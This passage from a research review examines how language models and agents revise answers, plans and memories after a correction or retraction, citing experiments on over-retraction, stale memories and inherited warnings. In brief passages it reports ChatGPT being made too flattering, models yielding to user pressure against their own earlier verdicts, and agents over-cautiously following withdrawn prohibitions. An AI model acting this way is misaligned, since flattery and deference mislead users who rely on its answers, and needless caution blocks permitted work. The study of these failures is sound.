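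| | Persuaded by the model that had been right | Persuaded by the model that had been wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Told the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Not told | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, the model's record made no reliable difference. With feedback, people mostly started out trusting the model and lost trust when they saw it fail. A correction is one of the few ways users of a real assistant learn that it was wrong, so a correction written to protect their trust could deprive them of the information they need to adjust that trust.

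Ecker and colleagues' experiments on discrediting sources also suggest that a loss of trust can be useful. In their study, 292 people read invented news articles, and the researchers rated how much each person relied on a false claim, from 0 to 10. People who never saw the claim scored 4.11, and people who saw it uncorrected scored 6.87. A correction lowered the score to 4.62, which left 18 percent of the claim's influence. Revealing the source's conflict of interest lowered it to 5.17, which left 38 percent. Only doing both removed nearly all of the influence, lowering the score to 4.17 and leaving 2 percent.

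But the distrust spread to other claims. In a second experiment, learning that a person had a record of false statements lowered belief in that person's new claims from 5.86 to 4.10. This is a sensible reaction to a habitual liar. But if one arithmetic mistake made the hospital manager doubt everything the assistant says, the manager would reject many correct answers, a kind of over-retraction.

Judging an assistant by how many mistakes it admits can also mislead users. Suppose one assistant makes 10 errors in 100 answers and corrects 8 of them, while another makes 20 and corrects 2. A user who counts corrections will think the second is four times as reliable, although it makes twice as many errors. Punishing every admission would also give companies a reason to keep quiet about errors. Some credit for self-correction is reasonable for that reason, and because an assistant that finds its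 own mistakes is more useful than one that doesn't.

One participant said, "Knowing he can correct misinformation makes me more confident in Drew", but the researchers had scripted both the mistake and the correction, so the admission was no evidence that Drew would be more accurate next time. Users need a measure of accuracy that doesn't depend on which errors the assistant discloses, such as an independent check of a random sample of its answers.

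In the meantime, a correction could explain the error so that people distrust only the answers it might affect. The assistant might say that it counts equipment twice whenever two departments list the same item. The manager would then have a reason to recheck the light bulbs, but not to doubt an answer about a supplier's opening hours. None of these experiments tested whether people can limit their distrust in this way.

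### How many people the correction reaches

In an experiment, everyone assigned to a correction receives it. Outside the laboratory, many people who saw the original answer never do. If a correction cuts reliance by 60 percent among the people who read it, and 30 percent of the original readers do, it removes

0.60 × 0.30 = 0.18, or 18 percent

of the total reliance. A blunter notice that cut reliance by only 30 percent but reached 80 percent of readers would remove 24 percent. Improving the wording of a correction from 60 to 70 percent effectiveness would add 3 percentage points to the original 18, while reaching half of the readers instead of 30 percent would add 12.

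This calculation assumes that the people who read the correction had relied on the answer as much as everyone else. The correction removes 6 percent of total reliance if its readers account for a tenth of that reliance, and 30 percent if they account for half. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* similarly concludes that getting a correction to the people most likely to hold the false belief may matter more than perfecting its format.

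The comparison between Drew and the web page also depends on how many people see each correction. Everyone in the web-page group read the page because the experiment showed it to them. If only one in ten of Drew's users found such a page on their own, its average effect on belief across all users would be about 0.26 points instead of 2.61. Sen and Lee cite reach as an advantage of self-correction, since a message from the chatbot appears in the same place as the mistake. But the message reaches only users who come back to the conversation, unless the company also sends an alert. It also won't reach colleagues who read the figure in the manager's budget report.

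Companies have withdrawn faulty AI output several times since the start of 2025, apparently without contacting the people who had already read it. In January 2025, Apple suspended its AI summaries of news notifications. One summary, displayed under the BBC's name, had falsely said that the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive had shot himself. In January 2026, Google removed its AI summaries for some searches about liver blood tests after the *Guardian* reported that they were misleading. Both changes protected later users, but someone who had already used a summary to interpret a test result would have had to learn about the problem from the news.

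OpenAI gave a fuller public explanation in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering. Its post described what had gone wrong with the model but did not identify particular affected answers. Identifying them would have been difficult, because flattery can affect an answer without making any single sentence false. But ChatGPT saves users' conversations, so OpenAI could have added a notice to those held while the faulty version was running.

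## Do language models revise a conclusion correctly when its evidence is withdrawn?

If OpenAI had added a notice to old ChatGPT conversations, both the user and the model would have received it, and the model's next answer would have depended on how it handled the notice. People tend to rely too much on information after it is retracted, and language models sometimes do too. But on three of the four tasks that Park and colleagues gave them, models did worse when they should have kept their answer than when they should have changed it.

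### What a correct revision requires

Park and colleagues start with a body of evidence, E₀, made up of facts and the rules for using them. A notice withdraws some items, R, and leaves the rest:

E₁ = E₀ without R

Let Cl(E) stand for everything that follows from the evidence E, and f for the step that picks out the answer to a question q. The right answers before and after the notice are:

y₀ = f(Cl(E₀), q)

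y₁ = f(Cl(E₁), q)

The answer should stay the same if y₁ equals y₀ and change otherwise. To tell which case applies, a model has to set R aside and work out again what follows from E₁.

The notice is a bare retraction, which withdraws a statement without denying it. Suppose the evidence is that every cat is an animal and that Milo is a cat. Withdrawing the statement about Milo changes the answer to "Is Milo a cat?" from "yes" to "unknown", whereas a denial would change it to "no". A model that accepted the denial but kept the original statement would have contradictory evidence.

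In the selection task, three candidates have scores, and candidate A has priority. The rule is to choose the candidate with priority, or the highest scorer if nobody has priority, so the first answer is A. The notice then withdraws the statement "A has priority".

| | A's score | B's score | C's score | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer should stay | 9 | 7 | 5 | A | A |
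| Answer should change | 7 | 9 | 5 | A | B |

A still wins after losing priority because A has the highest score. A model that always repeated its first answer would be wrong whenever the answer should change, and a model that always struck A out and chose the best of the others would be wrong whenever the answer should stay. Symbolic programs such as Jon Doyle's 1979 truth maintenance system can avoid both mistakes because they record the reasons for each conclusion.

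### Ten models and four tasks

The ten models came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Mistral and OLMo families. All are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and have 4 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

Park and colleagues adapted the other three tasks from existing tests. In the location task, from a test called bAbI, the model reads a report that Mary moved to the kitchen, then a report that she moved to the garden. If a notice withdraws the garden report, the correct answer changes to the kitchen, but withdrawing the kitchen report makes no difference. In the logic puzzles, from a collection called FOLIO, the model decides whether a conclusion is true, false or unknown given some premises. In the rule puzzles, from ProofWriter, it does the same with facts and rules. For example, suppose Anne is blue and kind, and all blue people and all kind people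 are quiet. If a notice withdraws the fact that Anne is blue, she is still quiet because she is kind.

Each task had 500 starting cases for testing. The models first answered without explanation. After the notice, they answered again, either directly or after writing a brief reason. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Task | First answer | Should stay, direct | Should change, direct | Should stay, reason first | Should change, reason first |
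|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| Locations | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| Logic puzzles | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| Rule puzzles | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

The selection task gives the clearest evidence of over-retraction, because the models got almost every first answer right. But their scores varied widely around the average of 46.7 percent. When answering directly, Qwen3-32B kept the right answer 97.8 percent of the time and Qwen3-14B only 17.1 percent. OLMo-3-7B kept it 0.2 percent of the time, yet was right in 98.9 percent of the cases where the answer should change. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time in both kinds of case. OLMo's scores are almost exactly what a model would get by eliminating the candidate who had lost priority and choosing the better of the other two.

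Some of the written reasons contain this mistake. In one case, candidate S had both priority and the highest score, 837. After the notice withdrawing S's priority, two Gemma models correctly wrote that the highest score now decided the choice, but they chose candidate X for having "the highest score at 774". They had treated S itself as withdrawn. A hospital's purchasing agent that made the same mistake might stop buying from the cheapest supplier because that supplier had lost its "preferred" status.

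A different shortcut could explain the results on the logic puzzles. Whenever the correct answer changes, it changes to "unknown", so a model that answered "unknown" after every notice would get all the cases where the answer should change right and all the others wrong. Gemma 3 12B came close to this, answering correctly in 97.0 percent of cases where the answer should change and 12.2 percent where it should stay. Across the ten models, accuracy when the answer should change was higher than on the first question, which would be surprising if the models were working through the logic again. When the answer should stay, they abandoned at least half of the first answers they had got right. However, Park and colleagues made the 500 test cases from only 24 original puzzles by changing names, reordering premises and negating conclusions, so the evidence is less varied than 500 separate puzzles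 would provide.

The rule puzzles were hard from the start, and some models confused a lack of proof with disproof. In one puzzle where the notice removed the support for a statement, Qwen3-32B wrote that "the statement cannot be derived" but answered "false" instead of "unknown".

The location task was the only one where the models did worse when the answer should change. Qwen3-14B was right 88.8 percent of the time when Mary's location should stay the same and 56.2 percent when it should change. The accuracy scores don't distinguish lingering reliance, where a model wrongly keeps answering "garden", from wrongly answering "unknown". Changing the answer may be harder on this task because the model has to drop the latest report and also go back to an older one that had stopped mattering.

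In the location task's "should stay" cases, the notice withdraws an older report or one about somebody else, and the report that supports the answer still stands. A model that changes its answer has reacted to an irrelevant notice, so a mistake in a "should stay" case is not always over-retraction in the strict sense.

Larger models did better on the selection task but still struggled with the logic puzzles. When answering directly, Qwen3-32B kept the right answer in 40.8 percent of the puzzles and Gemma 3 27B in 26.4 percent. Writing a reason first raised these figures to 62.6 and 74.0 percent, which for Gemma was almost as high as its accuracy on the first question. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable and usually reason at much greater length, so they may make few such mistakes, but published results for them on this kind of task are hard to find.

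### Reasoning, instructions and training

When models wrote a brief reason, their accuracy on the selection task rose from 46.7 to 74.5 percent in cases where the answer should stay the same, but barely changed in cases where a different answer was needed. Where the answer should stay the same, Qwen3-14B rose from 17.1 to 97.5 percent, while Mistral rose only from 5.4 to 9.0 percent. Gemma 3 4B became much better at keeping its answer but worse at changing it.

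Park and colleagues also gave five of the models instructions on how to respond to the notice. One ended, "Do not change an answer merely because a withdrawal occurred." The most successful type of instruction was to judge from the remaining evidence. When the answer should stay the same, this raised average direct accuracy across the four tasks from 41.9 to 45.2 percent. A brief reason without any special instruction raised it to 68.6 percent for the same models.

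Even the small gain from instructions may not reflect a better understanding of withdrawal. On the selection task, telling models to judge from the remaining evidence added 8.6 points, but giving them a general instruction to be careful and accurate added 7.0. The comparison with runs without instructions is also imperfect because the researchers generated the models' first answers separately for those runs.

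Fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of a task, had a much larger effect. The table shows the five models' average accuracy when they answered directly, in cases where the answer should not change.

| Task | No help | Told to judge from remaining evidence | Trained on the same task | Trained only on the selection task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | 54.9% | 63.5% | 99.4% | |
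| Locations | 68.1% | 71.1% | 99.6% | 74.0% |
| Logic puzzles | 20.6% | 19.8% | 56.7% | 26.6% |
| Rule puzzles | 24.2% | 26.4% | 77.4% | 26.2% |

When the answer should change, average accuracy also rose on every task the models had trained on, from 55.0 to 99.7 percent on the location task, so the training didn't simply make them stubborn. But training on the selection task helped little on other tasks, and Llama's accuracy on logic puzzles where the answer should stay the same fell from 16.4 to 5.6 percent. A general method of setting evidence aside and starting again should have helped more on those tasks. The models may instead have learned the patterns of each task, such as how often "unknown" is the right answer. A company that wanted an assistant to handle withdrawn evidence properly would therefore have to test it on kinds of evidence that were not in its training examples.

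### Where the second answer comes from

A model's second answer might come from the original evidence or from its own first answer, since both are still in the context. Park and colleagues tried to separate these two sources by interfering with attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier text. They stopped the last position in the input from attending to the evidence, the first answer or both, without deleting any text.

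On the selection task, blocking the evidence lowered accuracy by 12.3 points when the answer should stay, while blocking the first answer raised it by 0.9. This is some evidence that the models were using the scores at that last step and that their first answer was not causing their errors. But the 0.9-point average again hides differences between models. Blocking the first answer raised accuracy by 22.2 points for Qwen3-4B and lowered it by 17.9 for Gemma 3 4B. On the location task, blocking either the evidence or the first answer lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points when the answer should stay, and blocking both lowered it by 39. The models could apparently get much of the information they needed from either one.

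These tests can't show whether a model reconsidered the evidence. By the last position, the model has already processed the notice and the repeated question, and may have carried information about the evidence forward through them. The researchers also left attention unblocked for everything the model wrote afterwards. On the logic puzzles, blocking made almost no difference on average, but the models may still have used the evidence by another route. Because the unblocked answers came from separate runs, blocking may not have caused all of the differences between the two sets of answers.

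### Models that keep an outdated answer

In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) found that small models made the opposite mistake. Each model answered a logic question, then answered it again after the premises were slightly edited. When Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B were right at first and the edit changed the correct answer, they kept their old answer 60 percent of the time. They never changed an answer because of an irrelevant new fact. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered "uncertain" to every revised question, so it got the questions with removed support right only because "uncertain" was the correct answer to them.

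Each model answered only 20 or 30 questions, so these percentages are rough, but the result for Qwen3-4B is consistent with Park and colleagues' experiments. On ProofWriter puzzles, the model got none of Dhanda's cases with removed support right, and 15.4 percent of Park and colleagues' cases in which the answer should change. But on the FOLIO puzzles, where a notice also removed the support for an answer, it was right 91.0 percent of the time. A model's tendency to keep or drop answers on one task is therefore a poor guide to what it will do on another.

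An earlier paper, *Belief Revision* (2024), tested what models do when someone adds evidence. Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues first gave models two premises, for example that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. The models were supposed to conclude that she will study late. The researchers then added a third premise, that she will study late if the library stays open. The expected answer became that she may or may not study late, because the library might close. In other cases, the third premise gave her another reason to study, such as having textbooks to read, and the conclusion was supposed to stand.

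The best models scored about 50 percent when accuracy was averaged across the two kinds of case. A model that never revised a conclusion would also score 50 percent, with 0 percent on the cases that required revision and 100 percent on those that didn't. Models that did well on one kind generally did badly on the other, and asking for step-by-step reasoning hardly helped.

But the expected answers are open to dispute. The question was what must follow if the premises are true, and strictly it follows that she will still study late, because under the first premise an essay is enough. Wilie and colleagues instead went with most of their human annotators, who took an open library to be necessary. Some of the models' apparent failure to revise their conclusions could therefore come from reading the question literally. Park and colleagues' selection task avoids this problem because its rule specifies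 exactly what to do when nobody has priority.

### Taking back an answer without being told

If only the assistant is in a position to spot a mistake, no one else will notify it. Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested whether models take back a wrong answer on their own. For instance, a model might wrongly name Hillary Clinton when asked for a politician born in New York City. They kept a wrong answer only if the same model contradicted it when asked separately, for instance about where Clinton was born. The model then continued writing from its wrong answer, and another model judged whether the first model admitted the mistake.

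The three models had 7 or 8 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 took back 26 percent of its wrong answers to questions of this kind, and the other two models took back 11 and 13 percent. On questions about the children of lesser-known parents, the rates ranged from 1.5 to 15 percent. Yang and Jia left out models trained to reason at length, which often stop to correct an error.

The rates are low partly because a model often ends its reply before it can correct the answer. Llama stopped right after the answer in 74 percent of cases of the first kind. When the researchers added the word "is" after the name, so that the sentence had to continue, Llama retracted 57 percent of its wrong answers, up from 26 percent. But the added word made no real difference on the questions about parents.

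Yang and Jia also trained a simple classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using a model's internal activity on unrelated questions. When applied to the model's own answers, the classifier was not very good at identifying the wrong ones, but it was much better at predicting which answers the model would take back. They call what the classifier detects the model's momentary belief. A model that gives the right birthplace when asked directly can still, by this measure, treat a wrong one as correct while writing it.

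When Yang and Jia pushed the signal towards "wrong", the models took back more than 70 percent of their answers, and pushing it the other way almost stopped them from taking any back. In the version with the added "is", Llama took back 97 percent of its wrong answers, but about half of all the answers it took back were right. Fine-tuning was more selective, raising the share of wrong answers that Llama took back from 26 to 85 percent while the share of its retractions that were justified fell from 90 to 78 percent.

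An assistant could check its answer by asking the model a factual question about it in a new conversation, the same kind of check that Yang and Jia used to select their cases. Their results don't show how many errors this would catch, because they excluded every wrong answer that the check missed.

### Evidence or pressure

Suppose the hospital manager replies to the filter count with "Are you sure? That seems high." This gives the assistant a reason to check its work but no new information about filters. If the manager instead says that the hospital has withdrawn the equipment list behind the figure, the evidence has changed. A model that drops its answer in both cases may seem to respond to correction when it is only deferring to the user.

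In an article for Stuff (2026), researchers describe a test in which a model first produces true and false statements about a film or book, then tries to verify them in a separate interaction. A user then mentions one of the false statements as if it were true, for example by claiming to love a scene that doesn't exist. Models sometimes accepted a statement they had earlier identified as false, even though the user had given them no reason to change their verdict.

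Some of the over-retraction in Park and colleagues' experiments could have a similar cause. When a user withdraws a statement and repeats the question, a model may take this as a hint that its first answer was wrong. That would explain why models changed their answers even when the withdrawn report was irrelevant. To test this, researchers could repeat the question without withdrawing anything and count how often the model changes its answer. They could also test withdrawal and pressure separately by giving some models a neutral notice that a crucial fact has been withdrawn and others an insistent complaint with no new facts. A model that revises based on evidence should change its answer only after the notice.

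### Information a model should disregard

In experiments on support withdrawal, researchers mostly ask a question that the withdrawn statement directly helps to answer. Tests of the continued influence effect use less direct questions, and such tests are hard to find for language models. The warehouse fire story would be a poor choice for such a test because researchers have published it and its solution many times, so a model may have learned both in training.

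The closest evidence comes from models that grade other models' work. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In some requests, they also told the models that the text was a revision and gave a score it had supposedly received earlier. They picked this score at random from values below the pass mark of 4, so it contained no information about the text.

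The earlier score clearly lowered the ratings that seven of the eight models gave. GPT-4.1's ratings fell by 0.41 points on average and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's by 0.71, which reduced the share of texts that Claude passed by 22 percentage points. The models did not know that the earlier scores were random, so taking them into account may have been reasonable. But neither a warning to disregard the scores nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the overall effect. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested these remedies on only one combination of model and task in the scoring experiment. In a separate classification task, where the models saw an earlier wrong label, the warning did improve accuracy.

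This resembles continued influence, because a number the model was told to ignore still affected its judgment. But the model had never accepted the number as true, and nobody had retracted it. A closer test would give models a new story and use the same three groups and inference questions that psychologists use with people.

A retraction may have even less effect when it appears in a model's training data. In *Negation Neglect*, researchers fine-tuned a very large Qwen model on documents containing invented claims, such as that Ed Sheeran won the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. The documents repeatedly warned that the claims were false, but the model still treated such claims as true 88.6 percent of the time, up from 2.5 percent before training. When models were given the same documents in context, they recognized the claim as false.

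Models are also poor at identifying real retractions. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), they labeled only 12 to 18 percent of a set of high-profile retracted articles as retracted, though they rarely labeled a sound article as retracted. An assistant that cites research would therefore do better to look up an article's current status than to rely on the model's training.

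## Do agents act on a correction that arrives during or after a task?

In the experiments on withdrawn evidence, a language model read a notice and answered a question. An agent that receives a correction may also have to search again, change a plan or cancel an order. If it keeps notes in memory, it has to work out which are now wrong.

### A correction in the middle of a task

*AGIBenchmark* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on fifteen open-weight models on 24 invented everyday, office and technical tasks. Each agent attempted each task twice, once with the final information available from the start and once with an earlier version of one piece of information that was later explicitly corrected. The required result was the same both times.

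In one task, the agent arranges a conference trip by booking an outbound train and a hotel, replacing a return ticket that leaves only four minutes to change trains, staying within a budget and sending the traveller an itinerary. In the version with a correction, the task description first gives a start date one day too late. When the agent first uses a search or booking tool, a notice attached to the results corrects the date, and the task description shows the right date from then on. The agent fails if it books for the old date.

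Across all fifteen models, the agents completed 129 of 360 tasks when they had the final information from the start and 97, or 25 percent fewer, when they received a correction. The two best models also completed fewer tasks with a correction, dropping from 22 each to 18 and 20.

The loss can also serve as a rough residual share. Zhu and colleagues designed each correction so that a solution based on the old information fails, which means that an agent that never learned of the correction should complete none of the tasks:

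residual share = (97 − 129) / (0 − 129) = 25%

However, each agent attempted each version only once, and the same model can succeed on one run and fail on the next. In 52 cases an agent completed the task only without the correction, and in 20 cases only with it. A correction should rarely make a task easier, so those 20 cases were probably mostly due to chance. Chance alone would produce about as many changes in the other direction, so perhaps 20 of the 52 failures were also due to chance, which leaves the net loss of 32.

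Zhu and colleagues do not run a significance test, because all the models attempted the same tasks and the 72 changes are therefore not independent. If they were independent coin flips, a split this uneven would happen less than once in a thousand times. Three tasks (matching invoices, choosing a supplier and applying for a parking permit) account for 19 of the changes for the worse and none for the better, which would be hard to explain by chance.

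Some of the 20 improvements may also have been real. Seven came from the three programming tasks, where only one change was for the worse. These were the only tasks in which the correction arrived after the agent had started making changes. It appeared once the agent had saved its first edit to a file. The correction may have led agents to reread the specification and catch other mistakes, and it is easier to edit a file again than to return a train ticket.

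An agent can fail after a correction without having used the old information. In most tasks, the tool returned the old content along with the notice, so the agent had to read the source again, which took extra steps and gave it more chances to go wrong. It could also have made an unrelated mistake. In 31 runs the agent never triggered the correction, though 23 of these involved two models that completed no tasks in either version and so don't affect the loss.

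The scores show only whether the agent reached the goal, and Zhu and colleagues do not separate these causes. They probably could for many tasks, because they had already written a wrong solution to each one, based on the old information. Comparing the failed runs with these solutions would show, for example, how many agents had booked travel for the old date.

Most of the corrections arrived before the agent had done anything that needed undoing. To undo an action, such as an order for 2,400 filters, an agent first has to know whether it happened. Another part of the study tested whether agents would find out, using twelve of the tasks. In these, the first attempt at a booking, refund or similar operation returned a message that left its outcome unclear. In 235 of the 310 runs where this happened, the agent neither successfully checked the outcome nor successfully tried again. The operation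 had failed in 116 of those 235 runs, and the agent didn't complete the task in any of the 116.

### Memories that later events make outdated

Agents often get no explicit notice of a correction. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI assistants recognize that a later remark has made an earlier one outdated. In one example, a user mentions cycling to work every day and, months later, mentions a broken leg. The user never says they have stopped cycling, but the assistant should no longer plan a commute by bike.

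The researchers wrote 400 scenarios like this with the help of language models, had experts check them, and placed the two remarks in long histories of unrelated conversations. They asked three questions about each scenario. The first was whether the old fact still held. The second assumed the old fact was still true, for example by requesting a bike maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third was a practical request, such as for a commuting plan for the week, that mentioned neither remark. Another language model judged the answers, and it agreed with human judges 95.8 percent of the time.

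The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the systems they tested.

| System | Asked directly | Old fact taken for granted | Practical request | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5 | 22.0 | 63.0 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0 | 3.8 | 31.0 | 31.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0 | 2.0 | 23.0 | 15.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8 | 0.0 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0 | 76.5 | 37.5 | 68.0 |

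Chao and colleagues built CUPMem, a memory system that checks related older memories when a new remark arrives and marks those that no longer hold. With CUPMem, a weak model recognized outdated facts better than Gemini 3.1 Pro but handled practical requests correctly much less often. An agent can therefore fail to plan around an outdated memory even when that memory is correctly marked.

The low scores in the second column may exaggerate the problem. A user who asks for a maintenance plan because they ride every day has given the assistant newer evidence that they are cycling. The assistant should probably ask about the leg, but it has some reason to believe the user. Some of the expected inferences also rest on weak evidence. In one scenario, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot, and the assistant is supposed to conclude that the user no longer lives there,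 although the user could be on holiday. The models date from early 2026 or before, so current ones may do better.

Chao and colleagues also looked at where one memory system, LightMem, went wrong. For each new remark, LightMem looked up the three most closely related memories, and in 60.5 percent of cases these included the outdated one. But it flagged only 3.3 percent of those outdated memories for an update, so it usually kept both the old and new versions. When the researchers later asked directly about the old fact, LightMem retrieved the new remark 77.5 percent of the time, but more than half of the answers it then gave were still wrong.

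None of these scenarios contained a retraction. With an explicit one, the assistant would not have to infer that something had changed, but it would still have to work out what else the change affects. In half the scenarios, the new remark was about the same fact as the old one, such as where the user lives. In the other half, it was about something the old fact depended on, as with the leg and the cycling. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 92 percent of the direct questions correctly in the first half and 69 percent in the second.

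### Errors that an agent copies from its own notes

Some agents keep a single running summary instead of separate memories. After each step, a model rewrites the summary using the previous version and the latest observation, so any error in one version becomes part of the input for the next.

*KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) traces two errors through one run of such an agent in a simulated house. In the agent's summary, it was in the bathroom and a metal pot held an unknown substance. The next observation showed that the agent was in the kitchen and the pot was empty. The rewritten summary corrected the room but kept the claim about the pot.

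The false claim then remained through several more rewrites, although the agent kept observing an empty pot. Eventually the wording became ambiguous and the claim disappeared without any explicit correction. Meanwhile, the stated location became wrong again, even though the agent was still in the kitchen.

A test right after the first update would have counted the location as corrected, just as an immediate test can make a fact-check's effect look more lasting than it is. A test at the end would have found no false claim about the pot, but an agent whose summary omits the pot may not know that it is empty and ready to use. Choi and colleagues chose this run after the fact, and their models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters. The example shows that these failures can happen, but not how often.

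An error can also return through the agent's own behaviour. Many agents save records of past tasks, along with general rules that a model has drawn from them. Suppose the purchasing agent has a rule to order 200 filters a month, based on the wrong figure of 2,400 a year. After a year, its records contain twelve orders of 200. If someone then deletes the rule, the agent may infer from those orders that the hospital needs 200 filters a month.

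Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this "error reproduction" in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. They point out that deleting a rule does not change the records of tasks carried out under it, or remove later rules drawn from those records. They propose keeping only the records, writing fresh guidance for each task and discarding it afterwards. The table compares this with a version that saved the guidance for later tasks. ALFWorld simulates household tasks, and WebShop simulates buying from an online shop.

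| Model | Tasks | Success when guidance was saved | Success when guidance was discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | ALFWorld | 26.7% | 54.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | WebShop | 34.0% | 46.3% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | ALFWorld | 92.7% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | WebShop | 47.3% | 54.0% |

Discarding guidance helped in all four cases, but this doesn't show that errors were leading to more errors, because a sound rule can also mislead the agent on a task it doesn't fit. In a separate test on 30 tasks, Qwen3-Coder-Next succeeded 40 percent of the time with correct rules, 23 percent with no rules and 20 percent with deliberately incorrect ones. It completed only about one fewer task with incorrect rules than with none.

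Wang and colleagues also looked for reproduction more directly by tracing which older rules the agent had in its context when it created the records behind each new rule. They flagged a rule as harmful if tasks that used it succeeded at least 5 percentage points less often than tasks that didn't. In most of the six settings they examined, new rules were more likely to be flagged if at least one of the older rules behind them was also flagged. The largest difference was 55 percentage points.

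This is weak evidence that the older rules caused the new errors, and Wang and colleagues describe the result only as an association. An agent may retrieve certain rules mainly for difficult tasks, which would make both the old rule and its successor look harmful. A stronger test would be to plant a false rule, let the agent work with it for a while, delete it and count how often the agent writes it again. A second group of agents that never had the rule would show how often agents write it on their own.

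### Inherited warnings that agents don't check

An agent may also start work with notes from an earlier session or from another agent. If each note has a provenance record (a stored link to its source), the agent can check whether the source still supports the note, but it may not have time to check every note.

*When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) gave agents six one-line notes about a struggling business and let them look up the sources of two. One note warned against repeating a targeted discount because an earlier one had hurt customer retention. A newer record had withdrawn this warning, but the note had not changed. An agent that looked up the note's source would also see the newer record. A competitor then cut its prices again, and the agent had to choose one of five actions, including the discount.

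Six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, looked up the warning's source in about one in five runs. Choosing two notes at random would have found it in one in three. When the warning had been withdrawn, the agents still followed it in 77 percent of runs. The figure was 75 percent both in a repeat with new wording and in a different scenario about choosing a supplier.

The table splits the first set of runs by whether the agent saw the newer record. For the runs in the last row, Nakayashiki replaced one of the agent's two choices when necessary, so that the agent always received the warning's source.

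| What the agent looked up | Runs | Decisions that followed the newer record |
|---|---|---|
| The warning's source, by its own choice | 32 | 32 |
| Only other sources | 118 | 2 |
| The warning's source, because the experimenter supplied it | 150 | 145 |

Once the agents saw the retraction, they almost always acted on it. Most of the failures occurred because the retraction never reached the agent, so they were not lingering reliance in the strict sense. LightMem, by contrast, often retrieved the new information and still gave the wrong answer.

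Ten other models showed the same pattern. They followed the newer record in 92 of 250 runs when they chose what to check, and in 247 of 250 when they received the warning's source. But the models varied widely, and some looked up the warning most of the time.

It isn't clear why most models neglected this note. When Nakayashiki replaced the bad result and the prohibition with neutral text, agents looked up the source of the same note in 67 percent of runs, so a firm warning may seem more settled to them than a vague remark. The number of checks also mattered, as agents that could look up four of the six sources checked the right one 89 percent of the time.

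When agents could make only two checks, adding one sentence to their instructions raised the number of decisions that followed the newer record from 16 of 150 to all 150. The sentence told agents to prioritize notes that limit or prohibit an action they are considering. Showing the date of the latest source record next to each note had no clear benefit. However, the outdated note in this test happened to be a warning that restricted the most tempting action. If it had been about something else, the same instruction could have led agents to check warnings that were still valid.

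The agents' choices may also have been more sensible than these results suggest. They couldn't know in advance that the warning had been withdrawn, and skipping the check would have done no harm if it had still been valid. Nakayashiki's scenarios can't show how often inherited warnings go out of date in real use. The scenarios also covered only prohibitions that no longer applied, so the agents erred by being too cautious. An agent that failed to check an outdated permission could do something the company had since forbidden.

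### When only one record changes

In these memory problems, a retraction usually changes one record but leaves the summaries, plans and rules made from it as they were. In Nakayashiki's scenarios, the company's records changed but the one-line note did not. In the loop that Wang and colleagues describe, someone deletes a rule, but the records of behaviour based on it remain. The cyclist's broken leg changes what the assistant knows about the user's health, but not its separate memory about commuting.

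Suppose the purchasing agent has saved a note with the figure of 2,400 filters a year and used it to plan orders of 200 a month, write a summary that calls the hospital a large customer, and adopt a rule to ask for bulk discounts. When the correction arrives, the agent changes the note to 1,200. The plan, the summary and the rule don't contain the number 2,400, so searching for it won't find them. If the agent later retrieves the plan without the note, nothing in its context will show that it should order 100 a month.

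Deleting a message does not delete the memories an agent has derived from it. In a test described in *Forget the Lineage* (2026), a memory system wrote 967 memories from 2,795 turns of conversation. Such systems show the model related older memories when it writes new ones, so a detail can be copied from one memory to the next. *MEMOREPAIR* (2026) describes how saved outputs and learned procedures can also remain in use after their source has changed.

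Even when the outdated memories themselves are deleted, the agent still has to work out what should replace them. *MemShift* (2026) tested this with Mem0, a memory system for agents, by changing a definition that some answers depended on. After the researchers deleted the outdated memories behind those answers, Mem0 got only 25 to 31 percent of the answers right. Similarly, deleting the monthly plan would stop the purchasing agent from ordering 200 filters, but the agent would still have to work out that it should order 100.

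This mechanism doesn't explain every failure. When the summary with the metal pot was rewritten, the false claim remained even though the correct observation was available. Nobody has established whether agents failed in the conference task and others like it because of an old plan or for some unrelated reason. None of these experiments gave an agent a wrong answer, let it build plans and summaries on that answer, then explicitly retracted the answer and counted how much of it remained. How much lingering reliance comes from derived text is therefore unknown.

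An agent that deleted everything it had derived from a retracted answer would over-retract, as models do when they answer questions. The rule about bulk discounts might still make sense because the hospital also buys thousands of light bulbs. To decide whether to keep it, the agent needs to know what else the rule was based on, and a correction to the filter count doesn't include that information.

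## How does a withdrawn or disputed claim survive as it passes between models?

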